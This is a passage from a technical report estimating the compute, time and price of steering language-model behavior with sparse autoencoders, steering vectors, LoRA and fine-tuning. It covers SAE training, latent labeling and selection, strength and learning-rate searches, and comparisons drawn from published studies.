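The required buffer doubled when the number of latents doubled. For the 16,000-latent SAE, storage fell from 9.54 TiB to about 153 GiB. Once an SAE had trained on enough tokens to plateau, longer training barely changed the required buffer size.

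The fitted scaling law treats each replay as worth a little less than the one before:

effective activations = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of distinct activations, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. After R* repeats, one more pass is worth about 37 percent of the same number of new activations. The published constants give an R* of about 24 for 16,000 latents and about 8 for 128,000 (own estimate).

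In the running example, reducing collection eightfold would cut total compute by a factor of three with full passes, or two if collection stops at layer 20 (own estimate). The example trains on 8 billion tokens, six times the largest budget in the study, so a team should test a buffer on a short run first. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time, and each result in the main comparison comes from a single training run.

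The number of different activations an SAE needs also depends on the text and on how much loss is tolerated. With 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, the SAE needed 40 million different activations from Python code but 80 million from mathematical text. When the tolerated loss was only a quarter of a percentage point, the figure for code rose to 80 million. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents stayed high with small buffers, but those scores do not measure steering.

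### End-to-end training

Ordinary SAE training penalizes reconstruction errors of the same size equally, even if some change the model's output much more than others. End-to-end training replaces x with x̂ inside the model, runs the remaining layers, and uses the KL divergence to measure how much the resulting token probabilities differ from the original ones. The loss is this divergence, often combined with reconstruction error.

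Training an SAE end to end at layer l of L takes an ordinary forward pass, at 2N FLOPs per token, and a second forward pass through the layers above the SAE, at 2N(1 − l/L). Like a gradient-trained steering vector, the SAE also needs activation gradients through those layers, at another 2N(1 − l/L).

At layer 20 of 42, the total is 4.1N, or 37 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 7.9 billion for running the model only up to that layer to collect activations. Training the example SAE end to end on 8 billion tokens would take about 236 GPU-hours, while the ordinary method would take about 75 (own estimates).

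The gap widens when a team trains several SAEs, because each one changes the model's later activations differently and needs its own passes. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives an example with six SAEs at a middle layer. The compute for running the language model grows by a factor of 4 from the extra passes, 2 from running every layer, and 6 from not sharing passes between SAEs, for a total of up to 48. The factor of 4 assumes a full backward pass. If the model's weights are frozen and gradients stop at the SAE, six SAEs in the running example would need about 28 times as much compute (own estimate).

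Karvonen reduces the compute by training normally and switching to the combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens. In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. It took about half the time of full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at most sparsity levels, but did worse with only 20 active latents per token. For the running example, the final phase takes about 45 minutes on one GPU (own estimate). McDougall and colleagues used a similar short phase for some of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

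The short phase improved predictions but did not consistently improve the latents, raising some scores and lowering others on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. A developer who only wants a direction to steer with therefore has less reason to run this phase than a researcher who wants to replace activations with their reconstructions.

Full end-to-end training can also reach a given prediction loss sooner than ordinary training, although it uses more compute per token. In timing tests on Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 18,432 latents. Ordinary training took 59 hours to reach a loss of 2.60, and end-to-end training took 37. Lowering the loss further to 2.57 took end-to-end training 243 hours. Their method froze a partly trained SAE and fitted LoRA adapters to the language model around it, reaching both losses in about 12 hours. The adapters change the language model, which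 may be unacceptable if the aim is to study or steer the original.

### A comparison on one A100

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) timed several kinds of dictionary on a single A100 GPU. Each baseline made one pass over a billion tokens of web text. Their method, S2S, trains the latents at each layer to predict those at the next and makes two passes over the same text.

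| Training method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 2.1 hours | 4.8 hours | 8.2 hours |
| S2S | 3.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 6.2 hours | 18.2 hours | 34.4 hours |
| End-to-end SAE | 8.4 hours | 24.8 hours | 50.0 hours |

End-to-end training took four times as long as an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 Large and six times as long on Gemma-2-2B.

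The 8.2 hours are consistent with training either one SAE on the full billion tokens or 26 SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, on about 38 million tokens each. Training all 26 on the full billion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, more than three times what an A100 can perform in that time even at its peak speed (own estimate). Splitting the tokens would match S2S's second phase, in which each pair of neighboring layers in GPT-2 Large received 27.8 million tokens, or a billion divided by 36. Either way, the work comes to about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which implies that the GPU ran at two thirds of its peak speed, so most teams should allow more time.

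Kaneko and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-2B with each dictionary, adjusting the steering strengths so that every method changed the output probabilities by the same amount. The ordinary SAE shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.161 on average, the end-to-end SAE by 0.193 and S2S by 0.213. The ranking was the same for improving truthful answers. Kaneko and colleagues developed S2S themselves, and they tested only two attributes, with steering at every layer. Their results suggest that a different training target can improve steering with much less compute than full end-to-end training.

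## Labeling and selecting features after training

The latents of a newly trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. To control a behavior with one, a developer has to find a latent related to that behavior and check that adding its direction produces the behavior. A related latent can fail this check because its activations reflect the text the model has processed, while steering depends on how later layers use the added direction.

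*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows the difference with two latents from Gemma 2. One, at layer 8, activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it at low and medium strength had no steering effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, makes words like "hair" more probable, although other words activate it more strongly. Amplifying it at a suitable strength made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

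### Labeling the whole dictionary

Automated labeling uses one language model, the explainer, to describe each latent and another, the scorer, to test the description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use three steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent activates.
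2. Show the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the scorer the description and other excerpts, and ask which of them match.

In the running example, the first step takes about four minutes if the pass stops at layer 20 (own estimate). But ten million tokens may not be enough. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents, 15 percent of the latents never activated on this sample and another 15 percent activated at most 200 times. Only 1 percent never activated on text closer to the SAE's training data.

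The explainer needs one call per latent, or 131,072 calls for the example dictionary. Each call includes 1,280 tokens of excerpts, and instructions might bring its total to 2,000.

Scoring needs many more calls. In fuzzing, the scorer receives excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. In detection, it receives unmarked excerpts and judges whether the latent activates anywhere in them. For 100 excerpts per latent, fuzzing takes 19,600 input tokens and detection takes 17,000. If each call covers five excerpts, as in the paper's diagram of the pipeline, each method needs 20 calls per latent.

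*Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports that labeling a latent with one call costs about $0.0002 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a program that tests and revises each label over four rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, the program makes 13 calls and costs $0.006 per latent, 34 times as much as a label from a single call.

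| Work on 131,072 latents | Calls | Tokens per latent | Price (own estimate from published rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each, GPT-4o-mini | 131,072 | 1,000–1,400 | $22–28 |
| One label each, GPT-4o | 131,072 | 1,000–1,400 | $370–460 |
| Revised labels, GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 million | 17,000 | $790 |
| Fuzzing scores, Llama 70B | 2.6 million | 19,800 | $890 |
| Detection scores, Llama 70B | 2.6 million | 17,200 | $770 |

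Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their labeling at $200 per million latents, or $26 for this dictionary. That looks low for a 70-billion-parameter explainer. Their scoring prices imply a rate of $0.34 per million tokens, at which the excerpts alone would cost $57 (this report's estimates).

Scoring every label can take more computation than training the SAE. Scoring by fuzzing and detection with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 470 GPU-hours at the assumed speed, compared with 75 to 131 GPU-hours for collecting activations and training. About 70 percent of the scorer's input can be cached, which would lower the scoring time to 140 GPU-hours. Writing the labels takes about 25 GPU-hours (own estimates).

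A developer who needs one control can avoid most of this work by labeling every latent but scoring only the labels that match the behavior. Scoring 100 candidates with both methods costs about $1.30 (own estimate). A more expensive explainer is also hard to justify, since Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels did not score much higher than Llama 70B's. Some SAEs need no further labeling, because the same team and Neuronpedia have published labels for Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

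### How far to trust a label's score

Fuzzing scores agree fairly well with human judgment. Human ratings of 81 labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection. A cheaper method compares text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It would cost about $66 for the whole dictionary (own estimate), but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32.

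A high score doesn't prove that a label is good, because the test excerpts can reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The pipeline had cropped most activating excerpts so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the label, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.

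Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the marks on non-activating excerpts are placed at random. Only a few excerpts could reveal whether the scorers used this shortcut, and they contained no evidence that the scorers did. A separate test with another scorer and 49 latents did not show that the cropping changes the ranking of latents. Scores from one pipeline can therefore still help to rank candidates, but a fixed cutoff needs a control. Scoring a sample of latents with shuffled labels provides one and takes little extra compute.

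### Ranking latents on example texts

A developer who has example texts can find candidate latents without labels. The developer runs the 144 texts of the running example through the model and the SAE's encoder, and keeps each latent's highest activation on each text. The next step is to compute, for each latent, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the behavior has a higher value than a randomly chosen text without it. A result of 0.5 means the latent doesn't separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

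To rank latents for one behavior, the forward passes up to layer 20 take 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and the encoder adds about a tenth. This takes about 0.6 seconds (own estimates), roughly the same as computing a difference-in-means vector. Labeling the dictionary once takes more computation than ranking latents for 131,072 behaviors.

Labeling and ranking are closer in dollar cost because ranking needs texts for each behavior. Wu and colleagues paid $0.008 per concept for such texts. At that price, the cheapest labels cost as much as the texts for about 3,000 behaviors (own estimate). Labels also let a developer search the dictionary without any examples.

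With so many latents, some will separate a small set of texts by chance. If activations were random numbers, the best of 131,072 latents would score about 0.71 on 72 texts of each kind. With only ten of each kind, each latent would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of separating them perfectly, so the dictionary would more likely than not contain at least one that did (own estimates). Real activations are mostly zero, which makes accidental matches less common, but it is still worth testing the best candidates on new texts.

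### Scoring latents for a topic in 62 seconds

*Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) describes a method for scoring latents without a set of texts that lack the topic. The method compares the topic's texts with a large, varied reference set. A latent scores high if it activates mainly on reference texts whose embeddings are close to the topic's, and low if it also activates on distant ones. The method then uses the scores to change which latents are active for each token.

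Preparing the reference set took 12.4 minutes and only had to be done once for all topics. Each topic then took 62 seconds, compared with 333.6 seconds for fine-tuning. With preparation included, the method takes less total time than fine-tuning for three or more topics (own estimate). These times exclude training the SAE.

Computing embeddings for the topic's texts took 56 of the 62 seconds, and scoring the latents took under four. The fine-tuning baseline was adapted from a public notebook for GPT-2, and the experiments ran on older V100 GPUs, so the ratio may not hold for larger models or better-optimized programs.

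The quality results are also weak. The researchers gave the models everyday phrases such as "My heart is broken" and checked whether the continuations became medical. With an SAE at the first layer, the method's text scored 0.5 for linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.25 for the fine-tuned model, but the margins of error were about 0.3 for both. The fine-tuned model's text was closer to the medical topic. With an SAE at layer 6, acceptability fell to zero, and the sample output from the first-layer SAE also broke down into fragments.

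### Selecting latents by their effect on output

Label scores and rankings on example texts both measure detection, so they can miss latents that steer well. Paulo and colleagues tested this at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B by amplifying latents and measuring how well a language model could recognize the described effect in the generated text. This measure had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One latent made the model write words related to reputation, although its activations had no simple description. A developer who discards every latent with a poor label could lose some that are useful for steering.

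Arad and colleagues measure a latent's effect with one short forward pass:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the model's output table, after the usual normalization, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token.

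They combine that token's rank r and probability p as

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. On a neutral prompt, the second value is close to zero, so one pass per latent is enough.

With about five tokens in the prompt, scoring all 131,072 latents takes less computation than a few minutes of labeling (own estimates):

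| Work in the running example | FLOPs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Label every latent with a 70-billion-parameter model | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 25 hours |
| Compute every latent's output score | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 30 seconds |
| Rank every latent on 144 texts | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6 seconds |
| Compute output scores for 100 candidates | 9 × 10¹² | 0.02 seconds |

A developer can use labels or example texts to find candidate latents, then check their output scores with almost no extra compute. The output score alone doesn't identify the behavior, since it only tests whether a latent promotes the tokens associated with its own direction. It may also work less well for behaviors such as flattery, which have no characteristic vocabulary. The developer still has to search separately for the steering strength.

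Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High output scores appeared mostly in the last third of the layers. In the first half, which includes the running example's layer 20 of 42, the directions of latents tended to match the words that activate them, but their output scores were near zero. Latents between these two regions tended to score low on both measures.

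They then removed latents with low output scores and measured how often the remaining ones produced their promoted tokens. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 promoted tokens without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 with a minimum output score of 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Some improvement from the filter is to be expected, because it uses the same promoted tokens as the test.

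*AXBENCH* provides a more independent test. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, requiring a minimum output score of 0.1 raised the average steering score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's summary appears to be relative to the lower SAE scores that Wu and colleagues had published, so it also reflects other differences between the two setups. The filter removes weak latents without finding replacements, so the higher averages seem to cover only concepts whose latents passed. A developer whose best candidate fails must find another latent or use a different method.

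### Screening latents in a medical model

A more compute-intensive way to select latents is to generate full responses with each candidate changed and count the errors. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) does this for RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes chest X-ray reports.

They collected activations while the model wrote reports on 3,000 X-rays, and trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at ten layers. At each of four layers, they kept the roughly 500 latents whose average activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then switched off these latents one at a time while the model wrote reports on 100 held-out X-rays, and used a scoring model to count the errors. A latent became a candidate for suppression if errors fell and for amplification if they rose.

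| Stage | GPU-hours (NVIDIA GH200) |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations | about 6 |
| Training ten SAEs | under 1 |
| Screening latents | about 20 |
| Total | about 27 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model, from another paper | about 350 (H200) |

The screening covered about 200,000 reports, which explains why it took much longer than training (own estimate). The exact split between training and screening is uncertain because a caption in the paper lists all 27 hours as screening. The total also excludes the search for steering strength. In the running example, testing 500 latents on 100 prompts with 200-token responses would take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about 75 minutes at a tenth of the assumed speed, excluding any judging (own estimates).

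SAE training was short partly because there was little data. The 3,000 reports, of at most 512 tokens each, contain no more than about 1.5 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than the 8 billion used for the Gemma Scope SAE. At the four steered layers, 77 to 85 percent of the latents never activated. The result shows that a small SAE can supply candidate features for a narrow task, but not that it would cover behaviors outside radiology.

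Steering was meant to reduce invented, missed and misplaced findings. It raised a composite quality score from 31.5 to 33.2, a relative gain of 5.4 percent. Across 3,314 test reports, missed findings fell by 654, but false findings rose by 1,112 and total significant errors rose by 635. The composite score could still improve because recovering a missed finding both adds a correct finding and removes an error. A team that mainly wants to prevent false findings would therefore have to choose latents and strengths by the number of false findings instead of the composite score.

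Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the same method to two other radiology models and improved their composite scores by 7.2 and 17.0 percent. Each model needed its own SAEs and screening. The researchers describe their gains as moderate compared with those from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the 13-fold difference in GPU-hours is between methods that do not reach the same quality.

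## Searching for layer, strength and learning rate

Every method has settings whose best values aren't known in advance, so a developer has to try several. For a steering vector or an SAE latent, each trial means generating text while steering with it and judging the result. For a setting such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, each trial means repeating the training run.

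| Control | Settings to try | Work in one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | Layer, strength | Generate and judge text |
| SAE latent | Latent, strength | Generate and judge text |
| Gradient-trained steering vector | Learning rate, number of epochs, layer, strength | Generate and judge text, after a training run for every setting except strength |
| LoRA | Learning rate, rank, number of epochs | Train, then generate and judge text |
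| Full fine-tuning | Learning rate, batch size, number of epochs | Train, then generate and judge text |

Two formulas cover the main cost:

Steering search = candidates × test prompts × generated tokens per prompt × 2N

Training search = number of runs × cost per run

A candidate is one combination of settings, so five layers and 14 strengths make 70 candidates. The first formula omits the compute for judging and the 2N FLOPs for processing each prompt token.

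### Fourteen strengths for one concept

Wu and colleagues choose a strength separately for each concept:

1. Draw ten instructions at random from a public test set.
2. At each of 14 strengths, have the steered model write up to 128 tokens in response to each instruction.
3. Have another model judge every response.
4. Pick the strength that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

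Searching at just one layer requires 140 responses, or up to 17,920 generated tokens. In the running example, this takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs (own estimate), about as much as extracting a difference-in-means vector, which takes 2.3 to 5.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

Step 4 splits the instructions because the best of 14 noisy averages usually looks better than it really is. The five instructions not used in the selection give a fairer score. A developer who needs only the final control can run those five at the chosen strength alone, which reduces the total from 140 responses to 75.

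### Why generation takes longer than its arithmetic

The GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token it generates. In the running example, the weights take up 18 GB, and reading them takes 6 milliseconds at an assumed 3 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes only 0.045 milliseconds. Generating the 140 responses one after another would therefore take almost two minutes, although the arithmetic takes only 0.8 seconds (own estimates).

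Batching lets the GPU process many texts each time it reads the weights. If the program generates all 140 responses together, it reads the weights only 128 times, and the reading takes about as long as the arithmetic. Real programs have other overheads, so it is safer to plan on a tenth of the assumed speed, the figure used earlier for generation. At that speed, the responses take about 8 seconds.

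Different strengths can also be run in one batch. Nadaf copies each prompt once per strength and multiplies the vector by a different number in each copy. This gives the same results as separate runs and is three to eight times as fast, but it uses the same number of FLOPs.

### Counting judge calls separately

In the procedure above, the judge uses three separate calls to rate whether a response contains the concept, relates to the instruction and is fluent. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues tried a single combined call, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the response followed the instruction. They also found that the judge was much better at rating when asked for a short explanation before each score, which adds output tokens.

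Each concept requires 420 calls to the judge model. These calls cost about $0.045 at the gpt-4o-mini prices in the paper, assuming 400 input and 80 output tokens per call. That is more than five times the price of the 144 training texts. If a team runs its own 9-billion-parameter judge, judging takes 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 11 times as many as generating the responses (own estimates).

Trying more layers multiplies the compute needed for both. The table uses 14 strengths and ten prompts per layer, with generation at a tenth of the assumed speed. These figures are our own estimates.

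| Layers tried | Responses | FLOPs to generate | Generation time | Judge calls | Judge price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 seconds | 420 | $0.05 |
| 5 | 700 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 40 seconds | 2,100 | $0.23 |
| 42 | 5,880 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.6 minutes | 17,640 | $1.90 |

These figures are for difference-in-means vectors, which can be computed for every layer from one set of forward passes. Gradient-trained vectors also need a separate training run for each layer.

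The compute needed rises quickly with model size and response length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) swept all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. A full grid of 80 layers, seven strengths and 40 prompts would take 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about 22 GPU-hours at a tenth of the assumed speed, excluding any judging (own estimate).

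### A budget for 98,000 steering configurations

Nadaf gives a compute budget for function vectors, the difference-in-means vectors for simple word tasks mentioned earlier. The study covers 12 tasks with eight prompt templates each. Computing a vector for each task and template at every second layer of a 32-layer model gives 1,536 vectors. Testing each one at eight strengths on eight templates gives about 98,000 configurations. These totals are my own reconstruction.

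| Stage | Estimated H100 GPU-hours per model | Average time (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting 1,536 vectors | 3–4 | 7–9 seconds per vector |
| Evaluating about 98,000 configurations | 10–18 | 0.4–0.7 seconds per configuration |

Evaluation takes three to five times as long as extraction, even though each trial needs little compute. Most responses have at most five tokens, and the program checks them by matching text, without a judge. Responses of 128 tokens would mean generating about 25 times as many tokens.

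The evaluation estimate is plausible. With 50 test prompts per configuration and an assumed 20 tokens read and written per prompt, the arithmetic would take 1.1 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. The budget implies that the GPU runs at 6 to 11 percent of that speed. The extraction estimate looks high, because 2,880 short prompts need only about six seconds of arithmetic (own estimates). The program may take longer because it repeats passes for each layer or uses small batches. With more efficient extraction, the search would make up a larger share of the total.

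The final pipeline takes 15 to 24 GPU-hours per model, or 90 to 144 for all six models. The whole project used about 250 GPU-hours, including preliminary experiments that the paper does not report.

### Learning rates and repeated training runs

Fine-tuning requires a search over training settings instead of steering strength. For LoRA, this search is narrower because the best learning rate is roughly ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimated the ratio at 9.8 from sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the company suggests a ratio of around 15, based on anecdotal evidence. Training runs for behavior controls are often this short. For example, 24 epochs over 72 texts in batches of 36 take 48 steps.

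The best rate also changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, so a developer can use one sweep for several ranks. Without this information, a developer might test seven learning rates at each of five ranks, for 35 runs. A developer who already knows a good rate for full fine-tuning could test three rates near 15 times that value at one rank, then use the best one for the other four ranks, for seven runs. In the running example, this reduces the search from 15 minutes of arithmetic to three (own estimate).

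In larger projects, repeated runs use most of the compute. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on three tasks. A single run took two to six hours on one GPU. They estimate that the whole project used roughly 2,500 H100 GPU-hours, including ablations (runs that change or remove one part of a method) and configurations they did not report.

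The baseline grid has 20 settings for LoRA and six for full fine-tuning. Covering all nine model-task pairs takes 234 runs, or about 470 to 1,400 GPU-hours (own estimate). The rest of the 2,500 GPU-hours went to work outside this grid, so a budget based only on the baseline grid would be too low.

Even this search may have been too narrow. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning did best on a factual-knowledge task at 10⁻⁴, the highest rate tested. The tenfold rule would put the best LoRA rate near 10⁻³, but the LoRA grid contained only 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about four points on this task, and some of that lead could come from the choice of rates. On medical questions, the rule predicted a LoRA rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which was in the grid, and LoRA beat full fine-tuning.

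### Ways to search less

**Searching coarsely first reduces the number of responses needed.** In the running example, a developer could test 11 layers at four strengths with three prompts each, then the best two layers at seven strengths with ten prompts each. This takes 272 responses instead of 5,880 (own estimate). *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) similarly scans the layers coarsely, then tests finely spaced strengths at the best one. It discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80 percent of its tasks.

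A coarse grid can miss a narrow range of good values. Results also do not always have a single peak, so a search that assumes one could narrow in on the wrong range. When Wu and colleagues set an SAE latent to a fixed value instead of adding its direction, very small and very large values had similar effects.

The search should start with few prompts, because a small test set can rule out poor layers when the differences between layers are large. But a setting that works on half of all prompts has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three prompts in a first round (own estimate), so the first round should keep several candidates.

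The search can be limited to fewer layers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* recommends concentrating on the middle layers, which worked best for both traits and all three steering methods it tested. But on Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf found that vectors for naming capitals worked best around layer 5 or 6 of 32, which a search of the middle layers would miss.

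Measurements on activations can also rank the layers before the model generates anything. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′, the distance between two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. For vectors averaged over many tokens, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89 percent of the best layer's improvement, and the best of the top three achieved 100 percent. These results took 5 and 15 steered runs respectively, instead of 110. The ranking was less reliable for vectors built from prompts alone or from the last token. On a Llama model, even the best of the top three layers fell well short of the best layer for one behavior, survival instinct.

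The savings can be larger when each trial is a robot task. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which steers models that control robots, uses similar measurements to cut the search from 240 conditions per task to between 4 and 12.

**Reusing settings across concepts reduces the search computation per concept.** For gradient-trained steering vectors, Wu and colleagues list a grid of three batch sizes, four learning rates and four training lengths, or 48 combinations. Running all of them on ten concepts would take about 1.5 GPU-hours in the running example. If the chosen settings are then used for 500 concepts, the search adds about as much computation per concept as one ten-epoch training run. Running the grid for a single concept would take 54 times as much computation as that training run (own estimates).

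A shared setting may suit the average behavior but not the specific behavior being steered. Reusing a strength on another model is even riskier. In the function-vector study, the average vector had a length of about 280 on Gemma 2 9B but only 10 to 13 on Mistral 7B. If a program scales every vector to length one, a strength that suits Mistral could have almost no effect on Gemma.

### Signs that the search was too small

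Too low a strength leaves the text unchanged, while too high a strength makes it repetitive or incoherent. Wu and colleagues found that, for every method they tested, responses followed the instruction less and less well as the strength increased. At earlier layers, the concept also faded once the strength passed a certain point. A test of only two strengths could therefore try one that is too low and one that is too high, and miss a range that works between them.

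If the best value in the grid is the highest or lowest one tested, the grid should extend further in that direction, because a better value may lie beyond it. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) tested a wide range of strengths, from 0.25 to 32, at layers 8 to 25, which makes it less likely that the best strength lies outside the range.

Choosing settings by the wrong measure can also hide poor steering. To save compute, Wu and colleagues chose training settings for their steering vectors by how well the vectors detected a concept, without testing how well they steered. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, the gradient-trained vectors scored 0.910 out of 1 for detection but close to zero for steering. Varying the strength during training raises the steering score, as described earlier, so the low score was not due to a general limit of steering vectors.

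Sometimes a larger search does not help because the vector itself is poor. In Nadaf's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for producing antonyms reached 92 percent accuracy with one prompt template and 10 percent with another, even at the best layer and strength for each. If a vector fails at every layer and across a wide range of strengths, making a new one from new example texts is a better use of compute than searching a finer grid.

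## Comparing the totals for one behavior and for many

For a single behavior, computing a difference-in-means vector takes about a second of GPU time and full fine-tuning takes about 40 seconds, while training a new SAE takes more than a hundred GPU-hours. The table shows totals for the running example when the example texts are already written and the settings are already known. Training makes ten passes over all 144 texts for LoRA, for full fine-tuning and for the vector trained by gradient descent.

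| Control | FLOPs paid once | FLOPs for each behavior | GPU time for each behavior | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | – | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 seconds | 18 GB |
| Gradient-trained steering vector | – | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 20 seconds | 26 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | – | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 26 seconds | 32 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 39 seconds | 157 GB |
| Latent from a new SAE | 1.9 × 10²⁰ (131 GPU-hours) | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6 seconds | 33 GB |
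| Latent from a released SAE | 0 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6 seconds | 22 GB |

All figures are this report's own estimates. The memory figures for the gradient-based methods include activations for a batch of eight 200-token texts. The SAE has 131,072 latents and trains on 8 billion tokens. Its one-time compute falls to 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 75 GPU-hours, if activation collection stops at layer 20.

Memory matters more than compute when choosing among the four methods that start from example texts. All four finish in under a minute, but full fine-tuning does not fit on one 80 GB GPU.

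### Assumptions that change the order

Two assumptions in the table favor steering vectors over fine-tuning. LoRA and full fine-tuning need only the 72 texts that show the behavior, and so does a steering vector trained with a plain language-modeling loss. Vectors and latents need a search for steering strength, but fine-tuned models don't. The search described earlier tries 14 strengths on ten instructions and takes 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs if a 9-billion-parameter model judges the responses.

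| FLOPs for each behavior (own estimates) | All 144 texts | Only the texts the method needs | With the strength search added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent from a released SAE | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Difference-in-means vector | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 7.8 × 10¹⁵ | 7.8 × 10¹⁵ |
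| Gradient-trained steering vector | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ |

With the search included, the gradient-trained vector takes more compute than LoRA and about as much as full fine-tuning. The difference-in-means vector still takes the least of the four, but LoRA now takes less than 1.2 times as much compute as it does, down from 20 times. This comparison assumes that the developer already has a good learning rate. If LoRA needs its own sweep of seven runs, it again takes several times as much compute as a difference-in-means vector.

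Training compute also depends on the number of passes over the texts. Training a steering vector with a single pass over 72 texts takes 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, less than a full forward pass over 144 texts (own estimate). This is a lower limit, because one pass may be too few to learn the behavior.

Generating the texts can take more compute than all these differences between methods. In the persona-vector pipeline, generating and judging 2,000 responses takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which is more than ten passes of full fine-tuning take over 144 finished texts. A team that needs such texts can save more compute by generating fewer of them than by changing methods.

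For one behavior, none of these changes brings the compute for training a new SAE close to that of the other methods. Even the small 500-million-token run described earlier takes 5 to 8 GPU-hours, several hundred times as long as full fine-tuning.

### Steering scores in AXBENCH

Compute totals are only useful alongside a measure of how well each control works. *AXBENCH* measures this for 500 concepts at each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Scores combine the judge's three ratings described earlier and range from 0 to 2.

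Wu and colleagues took the concepts from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a matching latent in the SAE. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the SAE had 131,072 latents, like the SAE in the running example.

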